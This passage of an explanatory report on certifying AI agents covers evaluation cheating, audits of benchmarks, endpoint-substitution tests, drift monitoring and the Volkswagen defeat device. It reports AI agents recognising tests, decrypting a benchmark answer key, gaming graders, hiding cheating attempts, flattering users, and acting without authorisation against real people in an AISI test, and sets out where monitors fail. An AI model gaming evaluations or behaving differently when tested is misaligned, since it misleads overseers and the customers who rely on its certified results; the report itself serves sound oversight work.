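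Feedback from the examiner can also give away answers. Suppose an exam has 200 requests that each need a yes or a no. If the laboratory returns a mark for every request, the vendor knows all 200 answers after one attempt. If it returns only the total score, the vendor can still learn them in about 200 attempts by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the total rises. An error message from the payment tool is legitimate feedback, because the agent will get the same message in deployment.

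Instructions tuned to the exam usually come with the agent, so they are not hidden help. They may still make the result unrepresentative, just as a mix of requests that happened to suit the agent would. But if the shop replaces them with its own, the agent loses help it had in the exam.

None of these judgements depends on whether anyone meant to deceive. Likewise, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. It says so in *Background*, part of a December 2025 publication on cheating.

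### The BrowseComp incident

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that test how well an agent can research obscure facts on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking and then used the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that the model noticed that the questions were very specific and that each combined many conditions, which is more typical of benchmark questions than of questions from ordinary users.

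One run used 40.5 million tokens on a single question, about 38 times the median, according to *Eval Awareness*, a guide for developers. The agent searched normally for roughly the first 30 million tokens, then began checking known benchmarks for its question. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the agent ruled out one benchmark after checking 122 questions and sent out sub-agents to look for BrowseComp. The answers were encrypted, but the password was in the public source code, so the agent wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool could not read the file, it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and decrypted the whole answer key.

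Such detective work was rare. Anthropic found 11 questions that the model had answered using benchmark materials, and it had identified the test in only two of them. Most of the leaks came from ordinary public sources such as papers and blog posts. All 11 were still assisted passes, because a real user's question has no published answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar problem of test answers in a model's training data. The model found these answers during the test, so even a perfect search of its training data would not have revealed them.

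Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions to see how much the help had mattered. The model still answered eight correctly, and Anthropic's published description of the model lowered its score only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, depended more on the leaks. Anthropic also flagged 11 of its answers, but only five were correct in the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

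An agent can also fail a rerun by chance. One that answers 87% of questions correctly would miss one or two of 11 typical questions, so Opus's three failures do not prove that it had needed the key for all three. Rerunning some passes that raised no suspicion as well would show how many failures to expect by chance.

### Audits of agent benchmarks

In late 2025, CAISI searched the records of its own past tests for similar cases. An AI reviewer flagged suspicious transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case. CAISI found the following:

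| Benchmark | How the model passed | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found the solution in an online write-up | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 programming tasks) | Read a later version of the code, in which someone had fixed the fault | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 programming tasks) | Satisfied the automatic tests without properly fixing the fault | o4-mini: 5 |
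| CVE-Bench (15 hacking tasks) | Caused the required effect without using the specified weakness | Several tasks, by at least five models |

The write-ups and later code versions count as help, because a programmer who fixes a new fault has no existing fix to copy. In the other cases, the model had no help, but the grader wrongly passed it. On CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request designed to trap a server in an endless loop, but instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. An issuer should count such a result as a failure, since the agent never did the task.

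CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks but that attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly.

Newer models also try to cheat, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts by every model that AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor may miss some attempts. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of none that successful cheating has inflated.

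Elsewhere, cheating made a result almost unusable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
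|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as failures is cautious, but it assumes that a model that took a shortcut could not have done the task honestly, and the BrowseComp reruns show that assumption is often wrong.

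A few unearned passes can also invalidate a strict reliability claim. o4-mini satisfied the tests improperly on five SWE-bench tasks, or 1% of the benchmark, which would hardly change a ranking. But the refund agent's shop tolerates only one wrong decision in 200. If a reviewer finds that one of 598 consecutive passes was a failure, the run no longer supports the claim.

In an academic audit of eight agent benchmarks, a team at Berkeley built working exploits for all of them, according to *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*. A common weakness was that the agent and the grader shared an environment, so an agent could read the answer files or write fake test results. The audit shows what a dishonest vendor could achieve, but not how many existing scores are false.

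### The Nate case

The agents in these audits got help from files and websites, but in a US fraud case, prosecutors allege that hundreds of people helped the shopping app Nate. The app promised to complete purchases at any online shop with a single tap, and its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it could do so "without human intervention".

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. Its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the real rate and told people the data were a trade secret. Prosecutors say he raised more than $40 million. In a parallel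 civil case, the US securities regulator (SEC) also alleges that the app completed fewer purchases than he claimed (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025).

Saniger pleaded not guilty, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports. Both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026.

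If the allegations are true, hidden workers handled ordinary customers' orders as well as investors', so the help was also present in deployment, and the claim that software did the work was false. An investor who ordered a pair of trainers through the app would probably have received them, and a second order would have revealed no more than the first. Quinn Emanuel adds an allegation that the company prioritized investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. The automation records would have been much better evidence than any number of successful purchases.

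### Controls in the exam room

Examiners can make undeclared help harder to use, or look for signs of it afterwards. Each method works against some kinds of help and misses others:

| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment | Online answers, remote employees, undeclared outside models | Answers left inside the environment | The agent may lose tools it needs |
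| Unseen tasks | Stored answers, leaked keys, hints from earlier feedback | A helper who can solve new tasks | Writing and checking new tasks |
| Review of full transcripts | Searches for answers, interference with the grader | Help on the vendor's own servers | Reading time, missed cases |
| Equal budgets and permissions | Extra models, time or approvals supplied only for the exam | Cheap help within the normal budget | Detailed knowledge of the deployment |
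| Rerun without the suspected helper | Dependence on that helper | Helpers nobody suspects | Repeated runs |

CAISI reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked access to Hugging Face. But blocking all internet access also removes legitimate help, since agents in CAISI's tests used the internet mostly to install software. Under CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, programming tests therefore stay fully offline, but agents in hacking tests can install packages and visit approved sites.

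Leaving the internet open has its own dangers. AISI gave agents open internet access in its hacking tests to see what they could do under permissive conditions. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action by the agents against real people and organisations.

A sealed test environment can also contain the answers. CAISI once left a Cybench solution in a configuration file, and agents found it. Sealing the laboratory's copy of the shop also doesn't stop an employee from answering for the agent in the vendor's data centre, where the refund agent's model probably runs. Preventing this requires remote attestation or running the examination on the laboratory's own machines.

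Unseen tasks, such as the hidden variants in the skill exam, prevent an agent from passing with old answers. They don't prevent it from getting help from an employee or a stronger model, either of which can solve a new refund request as easily as an old one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic have instead built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, with tasks that have no honest solution. According to CAISI, some leading models cheated on these in a majority of cases. A laboratory could mix a few impossible requests into an exam, since any pass on one proves that something is wrong.

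Transcript review works best when the reviewer knows the intended solution. CAISI's AI reviewers became much more reliable at spotting shortcuts once they had it, and CAISI combines several reviewers' scores to reduce chance errors. Reading every transcript by hand is slow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, which would take one person more than 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

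Asking the agent is a poor substitute. AISI's models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. The reviewer therefore needs to read the actions as well as the reasoning. Even a complete record of the actions will not show who wrote the vendor's replies.

Equal budgets would have exposed the BrowseComp run, since few customers would pay for 38 times the usual number of tokens. But a strict limit could also cut off legitimate work on an unusually hard question, so it may be better to flag expensive runs for review than to stop them. Evaluators need to set permissions with the same care. CAISI learned only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without. Its CVE-Bench instructions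 also did not say that the agent must use the specified weakness. CAISI now states this rule and counts a violation as a failure.

Rerunning the test without the helper is the most direct way to find out whether the agent can pass alone. This takes little work if only a few passes look suspicious. But someone must already suspect the helper and be able to remove it. A shop that thinks a vendor's employees are answering its messages, for example, cannot remove them.

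### Whether repetition exposes assistance

Repeated exams are hard on a helper who is sometimes unavailable. Suppose the refund agent has a 10% chance of passing its monthly exam alone and always passes with an employee's help. If the employee can attend 80% of the exams, the chance of passing any one is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the chance of passing 12 in a row is 0.82¹², or 9%. If the helper is a stronger model that answers at any hour, the agent passes all 12, and the year of passes reveals nothing.

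Price matters in the same way. Suppose help costs $2 per request from an employee and 5 cents from a stronger model. Help with 12 exams of 200 requests each then costs $4,800 or $120, and a vendor might pay either for a valuable certificate. But if the laboratory hides its requests among the shop's normal traffic, a vendor that cannot tell which requests are tests has to provide help with all of them. At 100 requests a day, this costs $73,000 a year with employees and $1,825 with the model.

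Paying the employee is probably no longer worthwhile, so the hidden tests will show the agent's true ability. The second model is so cheap that the vendor may leave it on for everyone. The shop then gets the performance that the tests measured, and the remaining fault is that the second model is missing from the credential. Repeating the tests cannot reveal that omission, but inspecting the vendor's software or bills could.

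Human workers can also run short when demand rises. Nate's workers allegedly could not keep up alone, and as the 2021 holiday season approached, Saniger told his engineers to build bots to complete some of the orders. Several thousand test requests in an hour would strain a hidden call centre more than the same number spread over a year, though a cloud service would handle them with little difficulty.

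Shortcuts that an agent finds for itself are easier to catch through repetition, provided someone reads the transcripts. An agent that attempts shortcuts at the 12.6% rate AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol has a 93% chance of attempting at least one in 20 independent runs. If the examiner looks only at scores, the extra runs give the agent more opportunities to succeed by cheating.

Help can also become easier to get each time a test is repeated. Opus used millions of tokens to find the BrowseComp answer key, but it then had the answers to all 1,266 questions. An agent that kept them in memory could retake the test with very little computation. Agents without memory can still leave hints for later ones. Anthropic found that some shopping sites turn search queries into permanent public pages, so one agent's search terms may appear in another's results. A laboratory that repeats the same questions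 on the open web may therefore be giving later agents more help.

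## Measurements of deployed agents that changed

An agent can pass an exam without help, behave the same way at work, and still perform worse a month later because something in it or around it has changed. The company that operates the agent will hear about only some of these changes.

### Sources of drift

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Can the operator know? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer releases an update | Only if the developer announces it |
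| How the provider runs the model | The provider compresses the model to save money, or a bug reaches its servers | Rarely |
| Instructions | Someone rewords the refund policy | Yes for its own instructions, often not for those a supplier adds |
| Tools | The payment company changes how it treats repeated payments | Yes for its own tools, often not for other companies' |
| Memory | Notes pile up about customers who mentioned a lawyer | Yes, if somebody reads the notes |
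| The world | Fraudsters learn which excuses work | Only from the agent's results |

Developers do not announce every update. OpenAI released several major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within about a year. It did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A model's hidden instructions can also change without the provider's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, received a version with altered instructions. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

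Changes in the world around an agent are the hardest source to trace, because no version number changes with them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into complaints that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had got worse. The team found several small faults but no single large one. It also found that customers were connecting Codex to more outside tools over time, and its tests suggested that simpler set-ups worked better. Some of the decline may therefore have come from how people used the agent.

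### Comparing a rented model with a reference copy

Most vendors rent a model from a provider and send requests to an internet address called an endpoint. The provider can save money by *quantising* the model (storing its weights with fewer digits) or by quietly sending some requests to a smaller model. If the developer has published the weights, an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's.

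Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models, collects about ten answers to each, and calculates

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the genuine copy, y and y′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is an average, and k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the endpoint runs something else, its answers resemble each other more than they resemble the genuine ones, and the result is larger. The auditor compares pairs of batches from the genuine copy to find how large the result can get by chance.

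In simulations with quantised and watermarked models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed.)

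A different model is not always worse. On a programming test, the size of the statistical difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. A laboratory that detects a substitution should therefore re-test the agent before deciding that its credential is wrong.

### How reliable these comparisons are

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, are much more pessimistic about tests that use only a model's text. They ran the same equality test on models quantised to 8 bits per weight, a fairly mild form of compression. The test caught the substitution less than 20% of the time for smaller models. It did better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model and the rest were genuine, it reported a substitution about as often as it would for an honest provider.

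Other text-based checks did no better. Classifiers trained to recognise a quantised model's writing did about as well as guessing, with roughly half their answers right. Asking a model what it is revealed its family but not its size or compression, and a hidden instruction could often make it give a false name. Comparing answers word for word was too sensitive. Even with randomness switched off, no commercial endpoint exactly matched a local copy's answers on all 100 questions, because hardware and software differences were enough to change the text.

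In the abstract of a later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues call the text tests "query-intensive" and describe software-only methods in general as unreliable. They instead recommend trusted hardware, which is the basis of remote attestation.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried to fix two of these weaknesses, the number of queries and the risk that the provider notices the audit. The equality test repeats each prompt several times, and a dishonest provider could watch for repeats and answer them with the genuine model. The rank-based test sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations:

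1. The auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a genuine copy.
2. The genuine copy scores all 101 answers by how predictable it finds their words.
3. The auditor notes where the endpoint's answer falls in the ranking.
4. After 100 prompts, the auditor checks whether the positions are evenly spread. They should be if the models are the same, while a substitute's answers tend to bunch in one part of the ranking.

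Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 paid queries each. The percentages below are detection rates averaged over every proportion of substituted answers, from none to all. An endpoint that substituted no answers would fail about 5% of the time.

| Substituted model | Rank-based test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
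| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |

The rank-based test was better at detecting heavy compression, though only slightly for Llama. Both tests could barely detect 8-bit versions, as Cai and colleagues had found. Hidden instructions that disabled a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with average detection rates above 85% for the rank-based test.

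The three groups therefore agree more about the measurements than about how to interpret them. Text tests easily catch a completely different model or heavy compression, but they miss mild compression and occasional substitution. How much these missed changes matter depends on the claim being certified. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% after 8-bit quantisation, so an undetected substitution of that kind would hardly affect a capability claim. But the credential would no longer be bound to the agent that was tested, and even a small decline could make a reliability claim of one error in 200 false.

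The main disagreement is about dishonest providers. Zhu and colleagues say their queries look like ordinary traffic, but they have not tried the test on a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model to answer any prompt likely to expose the substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the mixing of genuine and substitute models by relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Its method estimates what share of a relay's answers came from a substitute, instead of returning only a pass or a fail.

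### Watching an endpoint over time

These comparisons need a genuine copy of the model, so they don't work for models whose developers keep the weights private. For those, an auditor can compare an endpoint's current behaviour with its past behaviour. The idea goes back at least to a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites it as evidence that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted over several months. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared versions that were openly different, so it did not show that a supposedly fixed model had changed.

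Chauvin and colleagues detect changes in a model by tracking its token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some endpoints report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log probabilities. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. In laboratory trials, this method detected a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the equality test.

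Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. These affected 29 endpoints (15%), although they tracked the average endpoint for only about 12 weeks. All but three of the changes involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints changed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

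Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real or whether any made an agent worse. Chauvin and colleagues compare one endpoint with itself, so their method cannot detect a provider that has substituted a cheaper model from the beginning. Cai and colleagues wanted to confirm a model's identity by matching its log probabilities against another computer's. Differences in equipment interfere with that comparison, which helps to explain why they have so little faith in log probabilities.

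Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method for detecting model changes on the rest. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens, so a tiny change in the model visibly shifts how often each appears. The paper demonstrates the method on 131 endpoints at 34 providers.

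### How long developers took to notice

Developers can measure their own services far more closely than outsiders can, yet several have published accounts of declines that their tests missed. The dates below come from OpenAI's report on flattery and two Anthropic reports, *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| What went wrong | Began | Correction | Days |
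|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged bad impulses | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | 4 |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | First fix 4 September | 30 |
| Some Claude answers contained stray foreign characters or broken code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
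| A new instruction to be brief made Claude Code worse at programming | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Detection took less time than correction, but not always much less. Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began. These cases are a biased sample, since a developer can report only the faults it eventually finds. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by an outside developer, dates another Codex fault to a release on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's investigation ended that month without identifying the fault, and the outside developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release.

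In most of these cases, customers noticed the problem before tests detected it. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did well on its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Anthropic's tests in 2025 missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In 2026, neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. By the time Anthropic published its findings, some customers had cancelled, and Fortune (2026) reported that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

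The routing fault shows how an average can hide a serious problem. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had failed, the overall failure rate would have risen by less than a percentage point. But a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so a few customers got much worse service than average. A shop that monitored its own requests might have noticed the fault even though it didn't show up in Anthropic's totals.

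A narrow set of tests can also miss a change that affects everyone. Anthropic tested the brevity instruction for several weeks without finding a problem, then ran a broader set of tests during its investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop. OpenAI's models increasingly used metaphors about goblins, a less harmful fault that no ordinary capability test would have measured. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI saw the pattern in November 2025 but found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 months later. It had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors when training an optional "Nerdy" personality, and they had spread to answers that didn't use that personality.

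None of the Claude faults in the table involved new weights, so a credential that named only the model would have stayed accurate throughout. A fingerprint of the whole agent might have revealed the 2026 changes to Claude Code, but it would have missed the 2025 server faults unless it also covered Anthropic's servers.

### How a monitor raises the alarm

Continuous monitoring can catch any of these kinds of drift that affects the agent's results, because it does not require knowing what changed. For each refund request, the shop would log the customer's messages, the agent's tool calls, the payment, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools in use. The version records help engineers find the cause later. In 2025, Anthropic saw complaints rise but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. The Codex team improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint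 to the exact hardware that had served the request.

Each decision then needs a label of right or wrong. A program can check whether the payment matches the order, an employee can review a random sample, and customers can complain. Each method has its own bias. A customer who wrongly gets nothing will probably complain, but one who gets $80 too much probably won't. Customers can even approve of bad behavior, as they did when an update to GPT-4o flattered them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it believes this probably made the flattery worse.

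With labels, the shop can use a *cumulative sum* alarm, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose the refund agent normally fails 1% of requests, and the shop wants to know quickly if this rises to 5%. After each request, the shop updates a running total S:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ)

The step x is the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at a 5% failure rate than at 1%:

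- after a failure, x = ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 1.61
- after a success, x = ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ −0.04

The alarm sounds when S reaches 5. S can't fall below zero, so a year of good work doesn't offset a later decline.

At the normal rate, the agent fails about once in 100 requests. Some 39 successes cancel one failure, so the total usually returns to zero before the next one. At 5%, failures come too fast for that. If the agent fails on every 21st request, the total after each failure is 1.61, 2.39, 3.18, 3.96, 4.75 and then 5.53, which triggers the alarm. Real failures are less regular, but the average gain per request is

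0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.041

so the total reaches 5 after roughly 120 requests. At 100 requests a day, the shop would learn of the change in a little over a day, after about five more mistakes than usual. The monthly test with 300 requests would have allowed about 64.

Chance can delay the alarm after an agent gets worse, or set it off when the agent has not changed. An agent that still fails only 1% of the time will trigger a false alarm about once in 11,000 requests, or every three and a half months. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but would also delay real ones. The alarm is less suited to changes it was not designed for, such as a rise in the failure rate to only 2%. The total then tends to drift downwards, so the alarm goes off only when failures cluster. That takes about 900 requests on average, or nine days, which is still much faster than the roughly six months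 the monthly test would need.

The monitor measures the agent's real work. If the shop took its "normal" rate from the exam, an alarm in the first week may therefore show that the agent behaves differently at work than it did under test.

### What monitoring misses

The calculation assumes that the shop learns of every failure. If it learns of only half and counts the rest as successes, the recorded failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the average wait for an alarm grows to about 475 requests. If it learns of only one failure in ten, the recorded rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is still below the 1% that the alarm treats as normal, so the alarm could stay silent for years. The shop could set the alarm for these lower rates, but it would first need to know how many failures it was missing. The most direct way to find out is to have employees fully check a random sample of requests.

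Labels also arrive late. If customers take ten days to complain, the agent will handle another 1,000 requests before the shop hears about the failures that should have triggered the alarm. At a 5% failure rate, the agent would make about 56 wrong decisions in total before the shop could react.

A cumulative sum is poorly suited to rare disasters because it counts a mistaken payment of $50,000 as one failure, the same as a refund that is $2 short. If the agent makes a $50,000 mistake once in 100,000 requests, the average hardly changes, and the money is gone by the time anybody labels the payment. Preventing such payments requires a limit in the payment tool.

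An alarm can miss a gradual decline if its baseline is regularly updated. A shop that recalculates the usual failure rate every month might accept 1.2%, then 1.4%, and eventually reach 5% without triggering the alarm. Keeping the failure rate from the original certificate as the baseline avoids this, but the shop then has to decide what to do when the rate rises only because customers' requests have become harder.

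An alarm does not identify the cause. Anthropic's engineers had access to all the software, yet they needed more than a week to find and confirm why Claude Code was discarding its reasoning. A shop that rents an agent would have to stop using it, or have employees approve its decisions, while the vendor investigated.

### Human approval in stages

Human approval can also come first and give way to monitoring as evidence builds up. Suppose a regulator lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician's involvement decreases in stages:

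| Stage | Physician's role | Highest error rate consistent with no errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | 3.0% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th patient | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The last column uses the same 95% bound as for the refund agent and assumes that the physician reviews all 500 decisions and recognises every error. The first stage can detect only common faults. An error affecting one patient in 200 has a 39% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance by the 500th. A severe reaction affecting one patient in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing by then.

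The order of the stages still makes sense. In the first stage, when the AI is least proven, a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, a review can only limit the harm. The short list of treatments protects patients at every stage, including from errors too rare for the reviews to find.

The weekly sample is the weakest check. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The chance that a week's sample contains at least one error rises from 18% to 64%, so one error is weak evidence of the change. A cumulative sum across the weeks would detect the change after about 120 checked prescriptions. That takes six weeks, during which the AI would write 1,200 prescriptions, about 60 of them wrong.

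Reviewing the AI's decisions also doesn't measure their results. If the AI never asks about an allergy, the physician reads a record that lists none and may approve the prescription. The error would appear only if the patient reported a reaction and someone connected it to the treatment.

The evidence from the first 500 patients also applies only to the version that treated them. If the developer later replaces the underlying model without restarting the count, the weekly sample will be the only check on the new model.

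## What software and device certification has recorded

Regulators and industry bodies have certified cars, payment systems and medical devices, in some cases for decades, and their records show how different ways of earning a certificate fail in practice. These schemes are not controlled experiments, and the products they certify differ from AI agents in important ways.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

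Every vehicle sold in the US must have a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. The emissions test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published speed profile, which for US city driving lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the profile is fixed and public, an independent laboratory can repeat the measurement, but the manufacturer also knows exactly what a test looks like.

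Volkswagen put this knowledge into the engine software of its diesel cars. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the method from the software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online:

1. When the engine started, the software selected a clean mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits, as they usually were.
2. It then tracked how far the car had gone and how much time had passed since the car first exceeded a set speed.
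3. It compared these figures with stored profiles. Each profile gave the minimum and maximum distance that a car in a particular emissions test would have covered by that time.
4. Once the car had strayed outside every profile, the software switched to a dirtier normal mode.

The number of profiles grew from none in an early version to seven and then ten. The last three also checked the steering wheel's angle. A car being tested on rollers doesn't turn corners, so turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out a test.

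The software could safely err towards detecting a test. If it mistook a real journey for one, the car ran cleanly for longer than necessary. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test has the same advantage, since it loses little if the suspicion is false.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and measured their emissions in ordinary traffic. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both met it when tested on rollers. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the emissions of the affected cars at up to 40 times the standard.

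Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator, CARB, still measured high emissions afterwards. In September 2015, when it was clear that the EPA and CARB would not certify the 2016 diesels without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). The regulators had this leverage because Volkswagen needed a new certificate each model year, even though the yearly tests had found nothing.

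More runs of the standard laboratory test would not have caught the cars, because the software would have selected the clean mode every time. A different laboratory test did help. When CARB put a car on the rollers and repeatedly ran one section of the standard cycle, nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the run went on. Changing the test would also work against simpler devices. Contag and colleagues found one in the Fiat 500X that relied on a timer, so a long enough run would reveal it. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The air conditioning was always off during tests, so an examiner could have detected the change by turning it on.

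Regulators have since made their tests less predictable. In September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* offers a seven-step method that tests the whole vehicle for suspicious changes in emissions, without access to its code.

The European Union had been preparing an on-road test before the scandal and made it compulsory for new car models from September 2017. Portable instruments on the car measure its emissions in town, country and motorway traffic. Cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and from 2020 up to 1.43 times. Later rules extended road testing to cars already in use, for up to five years or 100,000 kilometres. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to test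 a minimum number of vehicles on the market each year, and the European Commission can run its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

For the refund agent, the equivalent of testing a car in use is to test the copy the shop runs on the kinds of request the shop receives. The equivalent of CARB's repeated cycle is to alter an exam in ways the vendor did not expect and see whether the results change.

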